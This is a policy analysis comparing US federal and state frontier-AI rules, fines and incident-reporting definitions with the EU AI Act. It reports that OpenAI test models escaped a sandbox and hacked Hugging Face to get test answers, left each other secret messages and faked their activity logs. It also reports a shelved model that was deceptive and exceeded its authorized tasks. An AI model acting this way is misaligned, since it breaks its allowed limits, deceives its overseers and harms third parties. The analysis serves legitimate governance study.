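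Illinois went further in July 2026, becoming the first state to require large developers to hire an independent auditor every year to check whether they are following the law, as Levi, Ridgway and colleagues (2026) explain in *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*. The audits do not start until 2028, according to the law firm Latham & Watkins.

It is hard to credit the order's reports with any of this, because the companies' answers to BIS were confidential and there is no sign that state legislators saw them. The order did give the states a threshold and a model of disclosure to build on. According to *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi et al., 2026), a study of how to put SB 53 into practice, California's approach otherwise came from the academics whom Newsom had asked for advice. The study describes the law as a way to produce evidence for later policies and says SB 53 has already inspired the laws in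 New York and Illinois.

So a second stage did follow, but the federal government, which had received the reports, did not create it. According to CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework*, the federal government has actively opposed state attempts to regulate frontier AI.

State rules also did not get steadily stricter. In 2024 Newsom vetoed SB 1047, a tougher California bill by the same state senator, Scott Wiener. It would have required annual outside audits, incident reports within 72 hours and the ability to shut a model down. SB 53 dropped all three requirements. Some see this as a sensible retreat. The American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) calls mandatory transparency "the right starting point" for a technology that changes faster than detailed rules can.

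### The penalties side by side

Legislators in both California and New York cut their maximum fines before finalizing their laws. California lowered its maximum from $10 million to $1 million. New York had planned fines of up to $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones, but cut both by nine-tenths, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act*. California's earlier, vetoed bill would have tied fines to the cost of a model's computing, according to Future of Privacy Forum's *California’s SB 53*.

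The table compares the maximum fines with the cost of the same $100 million training run. The fine under the EU's AI Act is for a hypothetical company with worldwide sales of $10 billion a year.

| Law | Status | Maximum fine for a company | Share of a $100 million run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Defense Production Act, Section 705 | Backed the order's reporting duty until January 2025 | $10,000, or most likely $200,000 under the general fines statute | 0.01%, or 0.2% |
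| California, SB 53 | In force | $1 million per violation | 1% |
| New York, RAISE Act | From January 2027 | $1 million, then $3 million | 1%, then 3% |
| Illinois, SB 315 | From January 2027 | $1 million, then $3 million | 1%, then 3% |
| California, SB 1047 | Vetoed in 2024 | 10% of computing cost, then 30% | 10%, then 30% |
| EU AI Act | Commission can fine since August 2026 | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | 300% |

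The maximum penalty under California's SB 53 is a hundred times the figure in Section 705 of the Defense Production Act, but only five times the fine a company most likely faced for refusing to answer BIS. A company could be punished under the Defense Production Act for failing to answer, but SB 53 also penalizes releasing a model in breach of the company's own framework.

Would a fine of this size stop a release? An earlier example assumed that a three-month delay would cost a company $50 million. A single fine of $1 million would be far too small to make that company wait, even if it was certain to be caught. The $10 million in the vetoed bill would not have been enough either. The EU's $300 million would outweigh the delay if the company saw more than a one-in-six chance of paying it:

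$$p \times 300 > 50 \quad \Rightarrow \quad p > \frac{50}{300} \approx 17\%.$$

Penalties could therefore make a difference, but probably only at a level that no American state has adopted. Unlike the states, the EU can also restrict a model's access to its market. The European Commission has had this power since August 2026, as The Next Web reported that month.

### The incident that California's law missed

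In July 2026, OpenAI was testing how well two of its models, one of them unreleased, could carry out cyberattacks. It had switched off some of their usual safeguards and confined them to a sandbox, an isolated computing environment with no internet access. The models found a previously unknown software flaw, got onto the internet and hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, apparently to steal the answers to the test.

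*When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* (Arnold and Llerena, 2026) explains why OpenAI might not have had to report this to any state. California, New York and Illinois use the same definition of a critical safety incident, which has four categories. Three require actual harm, such as an injury or more than $1 billion in damage. The fourth covers a model that deceives its developer to get around controls, but only outside a test designed to bring out that behavior, and only if the incident shows "materially increased catastrophic risk". Arnold and Llerena thought the last condition was the hardest to meet.

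California's officials reached a firmer conclusion. On 10 August, an official from the Office of Emergency Services told a legislative hearing that the hack "did not meet the threshold", according to the San Francisco news site Mission Local. Later that month, the evaluation group METR and the research center Redwood Research published an independent report, which found that the agents had left each other secret messages and faked parts of their own activity logs. These findings make it harder to deny that the models were deceptive, but they do not settle whether catastrophic risk had increased.

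The size of the fine made no difference here because, as the officials read the law, OpenAI had nothing to report. The gap was partly deliberate, since a late amendment to SB 53 had limited some categories of incident to those that cause actual harm.

Biden's order might have done better in this one respect. Its four interim test subjects included finding software vulnerabilities and building exploits for them, and a company had to report such results whether or not anyone was hurt. If the models had been above the reporting threshold, OpenAI would probably have had to tell BIS about the test. But under the schedule in BIS's draft rule, the company could have waited until mid-November to describe what happened in July.

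Wiener believes his vetoed bill would have covered the hack. Nathan Calvin of Encode AI, a policy group, told Mission Local that it would have let the state start setting up mandatory audits and required companies to do more to prevent similar incidents. They may be right about the audits. The bill's shutdown requirement would probably have helped less, because it is useful only once a developer knows something is wrong. According to KQED, Hugging Face detected and stopped the intrusion itself, days before OpenAI traced it to its own test.

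In August OpenAI, which had opposed SB 1047, asked California to strengthen SB 53 (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026, *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents*). This is some evidence that disclosure can lead to stronger rules. But the disclosures that prompted the request were public, and they came from Hugging Face and OpenAI rather than from a compulsory report.

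#### Enforcement so far

California does not appear to have publicly fined any developer under SB 53. At the August hearing, Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the Assembly's privacy committee, said it was "unclear to date if anyone is actually complying".

On 16 November 2026, California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI over the hack. *California sues OpenAI for Hugging Face and other incidents* (Smalley, 2026) reports that the suit relies on the state's general law on unfair business practices and its law on public nuisances. Bonta alleges OpenAI admitted to losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. He also says it answered his subpoenas with "just a smattering of publicly available information" and similar material. If this is true, the state did not get full answers even though OpenAI was legally required to respond.

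OpenAI says it has worked constructively with Bonta's office. A spokesperson said the suit singles out OpenAI for a challenge every major AI lab has identified (Boone, 2026, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*).

Bonta wants a civil penalty of $2,500 per violation. If a court counted each of the 80 incidents as one violation, the total would be $200,000, the same as the most likely maximum for refusing to answer BIS. A court could count differently, and the total could be much higher. Bonta also wants a judge to order OpenAI to change its practices and give up any profits from them. Such an order could constrain the company far more than any fine under SB 53, but it would come months after the event, and only if he wins.

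### Federal promises without penalties

Trump's order of 2 June 2026 lets the government examine frontier models before their release, but only if developers agree. It rules out mandatory licensing, which Biden's order did not mention. Critics have said that it, like Biden's order, lacks force, since a developer that opts out faces no penalty, though that developer may still want the government as a customer.

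Officials can also influence a release informally, as their negotiations with OpenAI over GPT-5.6 suggest. But the hack points to a limit of pre-release checks, because a company can cause harm with a model it is still testing.

On 29 September 2026, Trump signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence (the administration's name for AI) with Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes it as a voluntary agreement on internal controls, audits and board oversight. According to *White House unveils 'super intelligence' executive order and industry accord* (Robles, 2026), the vice president praised the administration's preference for working with AI companies instead of regulating them.

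The accord had no dates until 3 December, when the companies agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December (Reuters, 2026, *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*). Minimum standards for internal controls are due by 31 January 2027. The companies also set January dates for board reviews (Stan, 2026, *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*). A company that misses a date faces no penalty (Faisal, 2026, *Trump's AI Task Force Gives Six Tech Giants Until Dec 31*).

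None of this binds the companies as a statute would. The White House was considering turning the accord into binding regulation, according to Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises*, but it has not done so. Companies that break their promises face an indirect risk, because a state could accuse them of deceiving the public. Bonta already says that OpenAI's safety promises were deceptive.

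The outside auditors are still a real addition, because Biden's order didn't require anyone outside a company to check its reports. How useful they are will depend on what the companies let them see. OpenAI invited METR and Redwood Research to study the July hack, but Mission Local reports that the company limited them to events between 26 June and 13 July, although it had detected irregular activity in May. The two groups also agreed not to examine how well OpenAI had investigated or fixed the problem. If the new auditors accept similar conditions, they may learn what a model did but not whether its developer acted responsibly.

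### Who could have stopped the models

The order's critics worried most that a company would find a danger and carry on anyway. Two events in the fall of 2026 show who had the power to stop that company.

In September, OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, a model it had planned to release in October. OpenAI's safety chief, Saachi Jain, said the model fell short of the company's standards in alignment tests, which check whether a model behaves as its developers intend. Reuters, in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026), cited a Wall Street Journal report that the model was more deceptive and had more trouble staying within its authorized tasks.

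Here, OpenAI found a problem and stopped, based on its own tests and its own standard. No American regulator is known to have ordered it to stop, and Biden's order would not have required it to. The order might not even have required OpenAI to report the deception, because deception was not on the interim list of test topics.

This is evidence against the most pessimistic view, that companies always yield to commercial pressure. But the decision came at a difficult time for OpenAI. Bonta had opened a formal investigation in August and served a subpoena on the company at the end of September, according to the California Department of Justice's *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (2026). OpenAI had good reason to avoid another incident, so a state official's legal powers may partly explain its restraint. One public case is also weak evidence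 of how often companies go ahead after a bad test, because outsiders may never hear of the test.

The other event concerns models available only inside the companies. Axios reported in *Anthropic, OpenAI employees fear models are too unsafe to release* (November 2026) that many Anthropic and OpenAI employees no longer believed their companies' strongest internal models could be released safely. Both companies had models far more powerful than their public ones, and the stronger models had been hard to contain or control in internal tests. Some insiders thought the problem could be fixed, while others wanted training to stop.

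OpenAI responded that new safety requirements could slow its releases. Anthropic said that keeping a model internal does not make it safe, and that the company might slow down or hold back.

The employees could object, resign or warn the authorities, but only the companies' leaders could stop the training. SB 53 helps the employees somewhat by protecting some of them if they go to the attorney general. It also requires large developers to send the state a summary of any assessment of risk from internal use of their models. But it does not let the Office of Emergency Services order a company to shut down a model. The European Commission's power over market access does not obviously help either, since these models are not on the market.

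Section 4.2 would also have let developers decide whether to halt training, although officials would have received the training plans and some test results. The critics' worry about the power to halt training therefore still applies in late 2026, even though the rules are stricter in most other ways. A ban on unapproved releases would not have resolved it, because the danger the employees described can arise before a release.

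### Limits of the comparison

We can't tell from the later laws whether a stronger order would have worked in 2023. The models of 2026 can do things that no model could when Biden signed the order, such as breaking out of a test and attacking another company on their own. A rule that looks too weak for these models might have been adequate for GPT-4. The politics had changed too, and OpenAI could more easily ask for a stricter law after its own models had carried out a hack.

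The new laws have also had little time to work. SB 53 has been in force for eleven months, the New York and Illinois laws have not taken effect, and the first compulsory audits are more than a year away. All three states define an incident the same way, so their reporting rules will probably miss the same events unless legislators change the definition. New York's 72-hour deadline would not have led to an earlier report of the Hugging Face hack if the hack did not count as an incident there either.
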